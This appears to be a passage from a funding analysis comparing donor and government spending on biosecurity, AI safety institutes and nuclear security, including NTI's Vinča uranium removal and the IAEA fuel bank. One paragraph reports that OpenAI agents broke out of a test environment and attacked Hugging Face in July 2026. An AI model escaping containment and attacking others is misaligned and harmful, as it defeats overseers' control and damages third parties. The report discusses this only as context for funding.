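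Prashant Yadav, a health supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a different criticism in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. He thinks the document lacks a cohesive plan because responsibility is so diffuse that the agencies compete with one another. If he is right, ASPR has said how it would spend $53.5 billion but not what it would do first with a smaller increase.

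Philanthropy could not close even the smaller gap, of more than $10 billion a year. Coefficient Giving expects to give about a fifth of that amount to all its causes in 2026.

### What donors give

Private spending is harder to total, because much of what health donors spend on infectious disease would help in a pandemic without being meant for one. The best starting point is an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that covers only grants intended for biosecurity. He estimated that donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave about $41 million in such grants in 2019. This was about a tenth of their giving to all causes. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

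The figure is old and leaves out donors outside the movement. It also predates Sentinel Bio, a grantmaker that works only on catastrophic biological risks. Coefficient has grown a great deal since the figure was produced, and expects to give $2 billion in 2026. If a tenth of that went to biosecurity, it would be $200 million, but the tenth is only an illustration and the actual share may be quite different. A range of $40 million to $200 million a year is wide enough to show which conclusions depend on the exact amount.

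The OpenAI Foundation's spending could make this whole range out of date. In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It did not specify in the pledge how much would go to biosecurity. One percent would be $250 million, about six times Todd's figure for 2019, but the foundation still has to turn the pledge into grants, and paying them out could take many years.

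The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust are far larger than the specialist donors. Gates has a budget of about $9 billion for 2026, and in 2022 Wellcome planned to spend £16 billion over ten years. Most of the Gates money goes to health and development in poor countries, including work on malaria and polio, and Wellcome mainly funds medical research. Both also support CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. Some of this spending would clearly help in a catastrophic pandemic, but it is impossible to tell how much from either foundation's total. For example, a laboratory that tracks malaria may be the first to notice a new virus, and a factory that makes childhood vaccines might be able to switch to a different vaccine.

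### The private share

The share depends on the government money in the comparison as much as on the donors' money. The table below takes both ends of the range for gifts intended for biosecurity and leaves out global health. (The government figures come from different years, and spending by other governments would lower all the shares.)

| Government money counted | Amount | Private share if donors give $40 million | Private share if donors give $200 million |
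|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, fiscal 2023 request | $264 million | 13% | 43% |
| Biosecurity programmes, fiscal 2017 | $1,640 million | 2.4% | 11% |
| All of ASPR, fiscal 2026 | $3,693 million | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| All federal biodefense, fiscal 2022 | $12,055 million | 0.3% | 1.6% |

On the wide definition, which includes all federal biodefense, donors supply between 0.3% and 1.6% of the combined total. On a narrow definition that covers only deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents, they supply between 2.4% and 11%. A $1 million gift would increase total spending on the narrow definition by a percentage several times larger than on the wide one.

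The prevention row needs more caution than the others. The $306 million that the Defense Department requested in 2014 for work with foreign laboratories is more than the budget office found for all prevention nine years later. Budgets may have shrunk, but some of this work is probably also counted under disease surveillance or in the $2.9 billion without a category. The private share of prevention is therefore probably below the 13% to 43% in the table.

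A fair comparison that counts donors' spending on global health problems such as malaria and HIV would have to count the government's too. The official biodefense total leaves out most of that government spending. The 2022 count includes only $61 million for the State Department, although the department ran the American HIV programme abroad, which costs billions of dollars a year. Adding the entire Gates budget of $9 billion to the official total would therefore give donors a misleadingly large share, over 40% of the combined sum.

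### Where donors are a large part of the field

Private donors pay a negligible share of the cost of stockpiling. From fiscal 2027, ASPR expects to need $120 million a year just to replenish its supply of one smallpox vaccine, Jynneos, which is about three times what Todd's donors gave to all of biosecurity in 2019. The government also already buys medicine for the stockpile, so if a foundation bought some, Congress could respond by appropriating less.

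Drug development is similar, at least in the United States. The administration's request for fiscal 2026 included $3.5 billion for NIH research on countermeasures, in addition to BARDA's funding. BARDA's investments had led to 110 approvals, licences and clearances by March 2026. A donor with $10 million could add little to a programme of that size, but might matter on a neglected part of the problem. For example, $10 million would equal the whole budget line for Disease X. That comparison somewhat overstates what the donor would add, because ASPR also funds treatments and vaccine methods that would work against many pathogens, including unknown ones.

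Private money probably makes up a large share of spending on policy research. The federal tallies have no separate category for such research, so nobody can calculate the share from them. But the Johns Hopkins centre that counted federal spending for years before the government did receives a lot of philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, each to be spent over several years. These grants are large for a university research centre, though tiny beside ASPR's budget. They also give the centre a reason to stay on good terms with a donor that wants more spending on biosecurity, although the centre's published method makes its totals fairly easy to check.

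The government budget is smallest for work on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. Sell and Watson list a State Department office for biological weapons affairs that received between $0.8 million and $1.8 million a year from fiscal 2006 to 2010. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the budget of the treaty's own secretariat at $1.4 million a year in *The Precipice* (2020). The Strategic National Stockpile spends $500,000 in under five hours, but a grant of that size for research on how to verify the treaty would equal more than a quarter of the annual budget of either the office or the secretariat.

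The federal government has long spent little of its biodefense budget on prevention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that only 2% went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. This may be partly because diplomacy is cheap. A treaty office needs a few dozen people at most, while a vaccine needs factories and clinical trials. A small budget is therefore weak evidence that an extra dollar would do much good. The State Department's figures also understate the government's effort, because the ambassadors, intelligence analysts and lawyers who work on the treaty draw their salaries from other accounts.

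## Who pays for AI safety, and how did small state budgets before 2023 shape the comparison?

Donors gave several hundred million dollars to AI safety in 2025, more than the combined budgets of all the state institutes that test advanced AI. In nuclear security and biosecurity, governments outspend donors by more than fifty to one by broad counts of spending. AI safety became the exception only recently. Before 2023, neither donors nor governments spent much on it, and the small total became a popular reason for giving to AI safety instead of the other two fields.

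### The old estimates

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made the best-known comparison in a 2017 article, *The case for reducing existential risks*. He estimated annual spending at $1 billion to $10 billion for nuclear security, $1 billion for preventing extreme pandemics and $10 million for AI safety research, and warned that these figures were very approximate. If the fields mattered equally and returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar for AI safety would have done as much good as an extra hundred dollars for pandemic prevention.

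Later estimates were higher. Todd found that donors connected to effective altruism gave about $40 million to reduce risks from AI in 2019, and 80,000 Hours used a total of about $50 million for 2020 in a guide published in 2022.

The $40 million is almost the same as the $41 million these donors gave to biosecurity that year, and close to the $47 million a year that foundations gave to nuclear issues. AI safety looked neglected because the totals for the other two fields included large sums of government money and the AI total included almost none, not because private donors gave it much less.

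The early AI figures also left out private money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, mainly because a partnership might give it influence over safety. At $10 million a year, that grant alone would have equalled Todd's total. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind also already employed safety researchers, but neither published how much it spent on them.

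The comparison also counted nuclear and biological spending more broadly than AI spending. The nuclear budgets pay for warehouse guards and satellite sensors as well as for studying how to avoid a war. An equally broad count for AI would include public research on making AI systems reliable, even if the agency didn't label it AI safety.

### Public research under other names

Governments funded some AI safety research before 2023. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme from 2017 to 2021. It paid universities and companies to build machine-learning systems whose decisions a user could understand. Another DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, funded research into ways to guarantee that vehicles and aircraft with learning components would operate safely, and a third funded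 work on defences against inputs designed to fool a model. In Britain, the government's research funder put £33 million into a Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme in 2020.

In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years. Most of that was to make AI more capable, but if 1% had gone to safety, that would have been $20 million, twice Todd's annual total for the whole field.

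Whether this research counts depends on what AI safety means. DARPA wanted tools that soldiers could trust, and its teams mostly worked on systems far weaker than today's. Most of the early donors worried about an AI system escaping human control, which DARPA's teams were not trying to prevent. The claim that states spent almost nothing is about right for that narrow problem, but wrong for AI safety in the wider sense that funders use now. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists recent calls from the private foundation Schmidt Sciences for research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. It also lists AI Forge, through which DARPA and the National Science Foundation pay universities for work on interpretability, control and robustness.

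The old argument still holds after a fairly large correction. If Todd had overlooked $90 million a year of public research as useful as the donors' projects, total spending would have been $100 million instead of $10 million, and the advantage over pandemic prevention would have fallen from a hundredfold to tenfold.

### What the institutes cost

The British government put £100 million in start-up money into a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) that November. Britain's science and technology department budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years, through 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). The department says the later sums would maintain current operations, although a flat budget buys less each year as prices rise. Mint's *AI oversight* lists £240 million from the government in 2025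 in addition to an annual budget of £66 million, but the £240 million appears to be the total for the four later years.

The government has since changed the plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October. If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control.

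In the United States, three different figures circulate for CAISI's budget in fiscal 2026:

- **$10 million** is what Congress allotted to it, out of $55 million for all AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The split comes from a letter to Congress by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.
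- **$11 million** is the baseline that NIST uses for its next request, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. The extra million may be money that NIST assigned to CAISI from its general laboratory budget.
- **$15 million** is an estimate of what CAISI could actually spend, by the Washington think tank IFP, the Institute for Progress. It adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI received for use over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

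Comparisons of CAISI's funding with UK AISI's disagree because they use different figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the new £120 million to $161 million. At that exchange rate, UK AISI had about $89 million in 2025/26 and was due to get about $80 million in 2026/27. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which fits $89 million against $15 million. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's funding at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which fits $10 million against $80 million.

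The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, though IFP puts the request at $27 million. NIST's laboratory programmes overall would shrink from $844 million to $729 million. Not all of the increase for CAISI would pay for safety, because NIST says the money is meant to promote American AI abroad as well as to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

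In Congress, H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and includes a figure of $20 million a year, less than the administration's request. The $100 million sometimes cited beside it comes from an amendment that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered in committee and then withdrew because he could not say exactly what CAISI would need. A bill like this normally authorises spending without providing the money, so CAISI would still depend on an appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) bill covering NIST's department was still a draft on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year.

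IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. IFP is an advocate, but it based these figures on a staffing plan that it checked against similar organisations. Its claim that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's £66 million as a share of the government budget looks too high. Britain's public spending is around £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending is around $7 trillion, so the American equivalent would be nearer $350 million.

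Other governments spend less, or spend in ways that are hard to compare. Canada gave its institute, also called CAISI, C$50 million over five years. Singapore's is part of a research centre with a budget of about S$10 million a year. Japan set up an institute in 2024 inside an existing technology agency and staffs it partly from several ministries, which spreads the cost over many budgets. The EU's AI Office both regulates and tests AI, and much of its staff works on promoting it. In 2025 the office invited bids for a contract worth about €9 million to help with safety testing.

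| Government body | Budget | Approximate dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $89 million |
| UK AISI, 2026/27, before the October increase | £60 million | $80 million |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, with the loan | $15 million | $15 million |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027, requested | $28 million | $28 million |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |
| Singaporean institute | S$10 million a year | $8 million |

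Adding the British, American, Canadian and Singaporean institutes to the whole EU contract gives about $130 million for 2025.

### What donors give

Manifund, a website where donors pay for publicly posted projects, keeps the most detailed list of private AI safety funders. Many of the figures are its own best guesses:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million (all catastrophic risks) |
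| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
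| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | $7 million | $33 million |
| Sum of the rows | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The sums include some dollars twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants and has its own row. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and has put money into Lightcone Commons, which runs joint grant rounds for several donors. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. That seems right, since leaving out Lightcone Commons and the four smaller funders would lower the 2026 sum by only 4%.

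Deciding what to count as AI safety matters more. Manifund reached $409 million for Coefficient by adding two of its funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI. Without that fund, the total for all funders in 2025 would be $481 million. But Coefficient's public database also leaves grants out. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training alone, more than the database shows for the entire AI fund.

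The 2026 column is largely planned spending. Coefficient's $1 billion also has to cover its work on pandemics. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Such plans are not always carried out. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of that spending, and the fund's website no longer mentions the pledge.

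Grants already announced are a more reliable guide. By mid-October, Coefficient's database showed $287 million in grants for 2026 from the same two funds, and Coefficient had announced another $160 million for an organisation called Resolution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $63 million. These total about $510 million, although some of the grants will last several years.

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, by the forum user PierreChuzeville (2026), presents a forecasting model that starts from a much lower figure for 2025, $220 million for "strict AI safety", but does not show the calculation. A narrower definition probably explains part of the difference. That definition cannot be much wider than technical research, because Coefficient's $351 million alone exceeds the model's total for all donors. Timing may explain more. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research, which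 studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is worth over $70 million across two years. A list of awards may count all of it in the first year, while a model of yearly spending would count half in each.

Donors outspent the institutes whether their giving is put at $566 million or $220 million. The larger figure is a better measure of what donors decided to give, and the smaller may be closer to what technical researchers could spend.

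### What companies spend

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on making their own models safe. That spending may well exceed everything donors give, but nobody can calculate it from public information. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a product customers will trust, so a company can count the engineer's salary as either safety or development. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling very advanced AI, but never gave a public dollar value for the promise.

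Company gifts to outsiders are easier to see but hard to value. Manifund leaves out Nvidia's pledge of computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on AI agents. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British laboratory that applies AI to biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Companies presumably value such gifts at roughly what a customer would pay, but supplying them can cost much less. Researchers also can't spend credits on salaries. Adding these gifts to grants at face value would therefore overstate private support.

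### How the comparison changed

Donors outspent the institutes by more than four to one in 2025 according to Manifund's figures, or by about 1.7 to one using the $220 million figure. For 2026, the ratio is at least four to one counting only announced grants, and about fifteen to one if every donor meets its target.

Donors clearly outspend the institutes, but they may not outspend governments as a whole. NIST alone has $45 million a year for AI research outside CAISI, and DARPA and the science agencies have far more. If $400 million a year of that research overlapped with what donors fund, private and public money would be about equal.

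Donors and institutes also pay for some of the same work, and the overlap is more obvious than in nuclear security. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes two grants, totalling $700,000, to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The tests were meant for the EU AI Office, which was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models in August 2026 but lacked the capacity to write all the tests itself. Founders Pledge says the British and American institutes also depend on outside experts. State money for testing is therefore a fairly close substitute for donors' money.

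Private giving has grown enough to lower the value of an extra dollar. Manifund's figure of $566 million for 2025 is about fourteen times Todd's $40 million for 2019. If returns are logarithmic and the problem is equally important in both years, an extra dollar in 2025 did about a fourteenth as much good as one in 2019. Todd counted only one group of donors, so the real growth was probably smaller. Growth to $220 million would put the fraction between a fifth and a sixth. The old hundredfold advantage relies on a total that has been out of date for years.

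But the field's importance has changed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a type of failure that was hypothetical when Todd made his table. If preventing such failures now matters several times more than it seemed to in 2017, some or all of the decline disappears, but nobody knows how much more it matters.

AI safety is also more dependent on one donor than nuclear security was on MacArthur. Coefficient supplied 72% of Manifund's total for 2025, while MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy was 32% to 45% in a normal year. Coefficient's share should fall if newer funders give what they expect to, but it would still be more than half.

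### Money from AI shares

Much of the new money would come from people and organisations that own parts of AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the most widely quoted projection to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion annually for all causes. The projection depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares.

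PierreChuzeville's model estimates how much money would reach AI safety. Annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when PierreChuzeville assumes that owners can start selling their shares. All of the increase comes from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. If the founders' stake in Anthropic changed by one percentage point, annual funding would change by $326 million, more than the model's total for 2025. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the $410 million for 2027 already looks low compared with the grants donors announced in 2026.

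Existing donors have ties to the industry as well. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also took part. Funders connected to these four investors gave $484 million of Manifund's $566 million for 2025. The money did not necessarily come from Anthropic shares, which some of the investors may since have sold or given away. But even Moskovitz's Facebook fortune depends partly on investors' views of AI, because Facebook's owner, Meta, is now a large AI developer.

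TNW raises the concern that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just as the need for scrutiny grew. This could happen if an accident caused the fall. If shares fell because the technology had stopped improving, that need would probably shrink too.

A fall in prices may also matter less than a delay in selling. In PierreChuzeville's model, the field could use only $920 million well in 2028, because it takes time to train researchers and build organisations. Halving the value of the shares would still leave $3.4 billion. But if the listings did not happen, the founders might be unable to sell enough shares to give much. Organisations that expand now because they expect that money are taking the larger risk.

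State budgets do not depend on the stock market in this way, which is a reason for governments to provide some of the field's money. But ministers can cut an institute's funding for reasons unrelated to its work.

### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a financial interest in how governments regulate it. Coefficient sometimes invests in companies as well as making grants. In October 2026 it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, would keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. According to the foundation's website, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

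Under the rule, Coefficient does not profit from these investments when it funds AI policy work. The rule doesn't cover what donors own privately, and Coefficient is looking for new donors, some of whom may have made their money in AI. Berger, its chief executive, says it is not "the Anthropic Foundation".

The Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors for work mainly in Europe and Asia. It has a stricter funding policy, refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This excludes the largest source of new money in the field, but the foundation still expected to raise about $100 million in 2026.

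The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case, because most of what it can give away depends on OpenAI's value. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team, whose work includes AI model safety. The foundation could still pay for good research, even research that embarrasses OpenAI. But if a grantee's findings led to tighter regulation of the company, the foundation's wealth might fall, and it could remove that conflict only by giving up its stake.

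## Can private money pay for operations that normally belong to states?

Private money can pay for operations that normally belong to states if the states involved agree, though it usually covers only part of the cost. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) provides the clearest cases. Yugoslavia would not give up the bomb material at its Vinča institute without a nuclear cleanup, so in 2001 NTI promised up to $5 million for one. In 2006 it offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a bank of reactor fuel that the IAEA would own.

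### The uranium at Vinča

The Vinča institute, on the outskirts of Belgrade, had a research reactor that the Soviet Union helped build in the 1950s. The institute shut the reactor down in 1984 but kept 48 kilograms of unused uranium fuel, enriched to 80%. The US government said this was enough for two and a half bombs. Philipp Bleek (2003), in *Project Vinca*, points out that this figure assumes a sophisticated design. A group building the simplest kind of bomb would have needed nearly all the uranium to make one.

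Unused fuel gives off little radiation, so thieves could have handled it safely. They would have had to take thousands of pieces weighing hundreds of kilograms in total, but the site had few guards. An IAEA official told Bleek that in the 1990s the institute's director let underpaid staff clock in and then leave for second jobs.

American officials had known about the uranium since the mid-1990s. They tried to get Russia to take it back, but Russia said it had no law allowing it, and nobody wanted to give the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević a bargaining chip. After he fell from power in October 2000, Debra Cagan of the State Department began working on a deal.

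The Yugoslavs would not surrender the fresh fuel unless someone also helped with Vinča's old reactor and its spent fuel, about 2.4 tonnes, some of it leaking. Laura Holgate, then a vice-president of NTI, told RFE/RL (2002) that Congress typically barred nonproliferation money from supporting anything that looked like an environmental project. The State Department could therefore pay to fly the fresh uranium to Russia, but apparently not to clean up the spent fuel and the reactor.

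In July 2001 Cagan asked NTI for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. NTI had earlier considered dealing with Vinča on its own, and had been talking to a company about surveying the site until Cagan told Holgate to "stay the hell away". Now Holgate wanted to know why the government couldn't pay, and so did Ted Turner when NTI's executive committee discussed the request. NTI agreed in five days to make the grant, its largest up to then.

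Negotiating the deal took another year. In February 2002 American negotiators, who were under instructions not to mention NTI's money, offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel and left Belgrade after two days without progress. A few days later Holgate flew in, and the Serbian science minister, Dragan Domazet, agreed in principle. He wanted NTI's pledge written into the American agreement. The State Department refused because it didn't think a private organisation should have a part in moving bomb material, so the two sides settled on parallel agreements. NTI had no experience of managing a nuclear cleanup and worried about liability, so it gave its money through the IAEA, which added about $2 million.

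The parties reached a final agreement on 15 July, after the United States promised to organise a donors' conference and hinted that other aid depended on the deal. On 22 August a convoy took the uranium to Belgrade airport, with 1,200 armed guards along the way and two decoy convoys on other routes. A plane then flew it to Russia.

The US government paid for the uranium's removal, and NTI's money was for the cleanup. Bleek lists American payments totaling about $2.5 million for buying, moving and processing the uranium, half of what NTI pledged. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NTI would cover most of a $3 million removal, but this seems to be a mistake.

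### Who paid for the cleanup

An IAEA official told Bleek that $5 million could not solve the spent-fuel problem, and the later bills proved him right. The IAEA's *EC Infuses Serbian Nuclear Relic Cleanup with Critical Donation* describes NTI's gift as seed funding. After a large European contribution, the project still needed another $25 million to send the spent fuel to Russia by the end of 2010. NS Energy lists who paid for the $25 million contract, and who had paid for repackaging the fuel and preparing to ship it:

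| Contributor | Shipment contract | Repackaging and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | $11 million | – |
| United States | $7 million | – |
| Russia | $3 million | – |
| IAEA | $2.9 million | – |
| Czech Republic | $1 million | – |
| NTI | $0.1 million | $4.9 million |
| European Community | – | $11.1 million |
| Total | $25 million | $16 million |

NTI paid 0.4% of the shipment contract and about 12% of the $41 million total. Most of the other money probably does not count as leverage, although NTI could claim that each of its dollars attracted seven more. Serbia had leaking nuclear fuel on the edge of its capital and would have had to deal with it eventually. By 2003 the United States and Russia were also close to a general agreement, covering more than a dozen other countries, on returning fuel from Soviet-built reactors.

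### Would the uranium have left without NTI?

In a press release from NTI (2002), its co-chairman Sam Nunn said that the project "would not have gone forward" without NTI, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage called NTI's efforts "critical" to closing the deal. Both men shared in the project's success, so they had reason to describe NTI's role generously.

Bleek's study is better evidence, although NTI helped pay for it and many of his sources are anonymous. It leaves little doubt that Yugoslavia insisted on help with the spent fuel, and the talks revived when Holgate arrived. The February deadlock is weaker evidence, because American officials had told the Yugoslavs about possible NTI money the previous August and then sent negotiators who could not discuss it. Domazet may have been holding out for money he thought he had been promised.

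Accounts differ on whether the government could have paid for the cleanup itself. The State Department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund could legally spend money despite "any other provision of law", but in 2002 the department said publicly that the government lacked the authority to fund the cleanup. Officials who had worked on the deal later told Bleek otherwise. One said that the government could "absolutely" have done it, but probably not in the time available. Others had not wanted to set a precedent or use up a small fund on environmental work.

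So the obstacle was at least partly a choice, and without NTI's gift the removal would most likely have been delayed. In September 2003 the United States removed 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Romania, apparently without NTI's help, so it might have removed Vinča's within a few years. But two Vinča scientists were already campaigning against the removal in Belgrade newspapers in July 2002, and a later attempt might have met more opposition. There is good evidence that NTI's money got the uranium out in August 2002, but not that the uranium would otherwise have stayed.

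A delay could still have been very costly, because the uranium could have been stolen at any time. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a theft that led to a nuclear attack was one in 10,000 a year, and such an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, removing the uranium two years sooner was worth $200 million. A gift that only speeds something up can therefore be worth far more than $5 million.

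Nunn wanted Congress to give officials more flexibility so that they would not need a donor next time. Several bills on the subject were before Congress in late 2003, but senior officials from the State and Energy departments had told congressional staff that they already had all the authority and money they needed. The United States later paid $7 million towards shipping Vinča's spent fuel. That payment may not have required a change in the law, because some of the fuel was highly enriched uranium, which nonproliferation money could presumably cover already.

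### A bank for reactor fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on low enriched uranium. The plants that make it can also make highly enriched uranium, so a country that enriches its own fuel comes closer to being able to build a bomb. One justification for enriching uranium domestically is the fear that foreign suppliers might cut off fuel for political reasons. An international reserve is meant to remove that fear.

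Diplomats had discussed such a reserve for decades. Buffett had asked Nunn for "a big idea", and in September 2006 NTI offered $50 million of Buffett's money on the condition that states provide another $100 million, in money or uranium, and that the IAEA approve the bank. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), Nunn had suggested a one-to-one match from states, but Buffett wanted two to one so that governments would do more than express support. He also set a two-year deadline, which he extended three times.

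| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2006 | NTI announces the offer |
| December 2007 | The United States makes the first government pledge |
| 5 March 2009 | Kuwait's pledge takes the total from governments past $100 million |
| 3 December 2010 | The IAEA's board approves the bank |
| 2011 | Kazakhstan formally offers to host it |
| 27 August 2015 | Kazakhstan and the IAEA sign a host agreement |
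| 25 August 2016 | Construction begins at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant |
| 29 August 2017 | The building opens |
| November 2018 | The IAEA signs contracts to buy the uranium |
| 17 October 2019 | The first 32 cylinders arrive, from the French company Orano |
| 10 December 2019 | The last 28 arrive, from Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom |

The dates of the contracts and deliveries come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). The bank was fully stocked more than 13 years after the offer, and fundraising took only two and a half of those years. Most of the rest was spent winning the board's approval and negotiating with Kazakhstan, which agreed to pay for the building and storage.

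According to NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*, every donor paid what it had pledged except the European Commission, which had offered up to €24.4 million and gave slightly less:

| Donor | Money the IAEA received |
|---|---|
| NTI (Buffett's money) | $50 million |
| United States | $49.54 million |
| European Commission | €22.8 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
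| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus hosting |
| World Nuclear Transport Institute | €10,000 |

The IAEA puts the total at $150 million, which should be enough to run the bank for at least 20 years without money from the agency's regular budget.

### How much leverage did Buffett have?

Buffett's $50 million seems to have attracted another $100 million. Under the leverage formula, he gets credit only for money that would not have come without his gift, minus the good that money would have done elsewhere.

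Suppose that each $1 million spent on the bank produces one unit of benefit. Crediting Buffett with the whole bank would give his $50 million gift 150 units. If all $100 million from governments came because of his offer, but would have produced 80 units in other programmes, the gift was worth 50 + 100 − 80 = 70 units. If half the governments' money would have gone to a fuel bank anyway, the figure falls to 50 + 50 − 40 = 60. If governments would otherwise have spent the whole $100 million on something better, such as removing bomb material from poorly guarded sites, and produced 120 units, the gift was worth only 30 units, less than the 50 Buffett would have produced by paying for a smaller bank alone.

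There is decent evidence that Buffett's offer brought in government money. The idea had made no progress for decades, and governments made all their pledges after the offer and under a deadline. However, states were also willing to build reserves without a donor. Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, more than the IAEA's bank holds, and the IAEA notes that the United States has its own reserve. The offer's main contribution was probably to create a reserve that no supplier country controls, which could matter a great deal to a country that distrusts both Washington and Moscow.

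### Has anyone used the bank?

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to refuel one large reactor for about three years. Its host plant says no country has asked for any since the bank began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. All 90 tonnes were still there in January 2026, when Galina Vologodskaya reported in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* that inspectors had rechecked all 60 cylinders.

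NTI expected this. In Holgate's words, "No one loses if the LEU is not used." NTI argues that the bank succeeds if a country decides against enriching uranium because the reserve exists, even if it then buys all its fuel on the ordinary market.

An unused reserve can be worth having, just as insurance can be worthwhile without a claim. But Holgate's remark doesn't account for what else $150 million could have bought. NTI also does not name a country that gave up enrichment because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enriching its own uranium, but its ambassador describes the bank as fitting the country's existing policy. The lack of requests is therefore very weak evidence for or against the bank, and we can only guess at its main benefit.

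The bank's rules also limit whom it can help. A country can buy from it only as a last resort, and must have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved questions about its compliance. Iran, whose enrichment programme had made the idea more urgent, did not qualify when the board approved the bank. The bank also stocks low enriched uranium, but reactors need finished fuel rods. Trend points out that few countries can make the rods and none has promised to do so for the bank's customers. NTI replies that reactors use too many kinds of rod for a single stockpile, while low enriched uranium suits most reactors.

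The bank drew new attention in 2026 because negotiators were discussing Kazakhstan as a possible destination for Iran's enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*. But the bank is not legally set up to take highly enriched material, and Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* reports that specialists think it would need a separate legal framework, new facilities and more money.

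### The right to enrich

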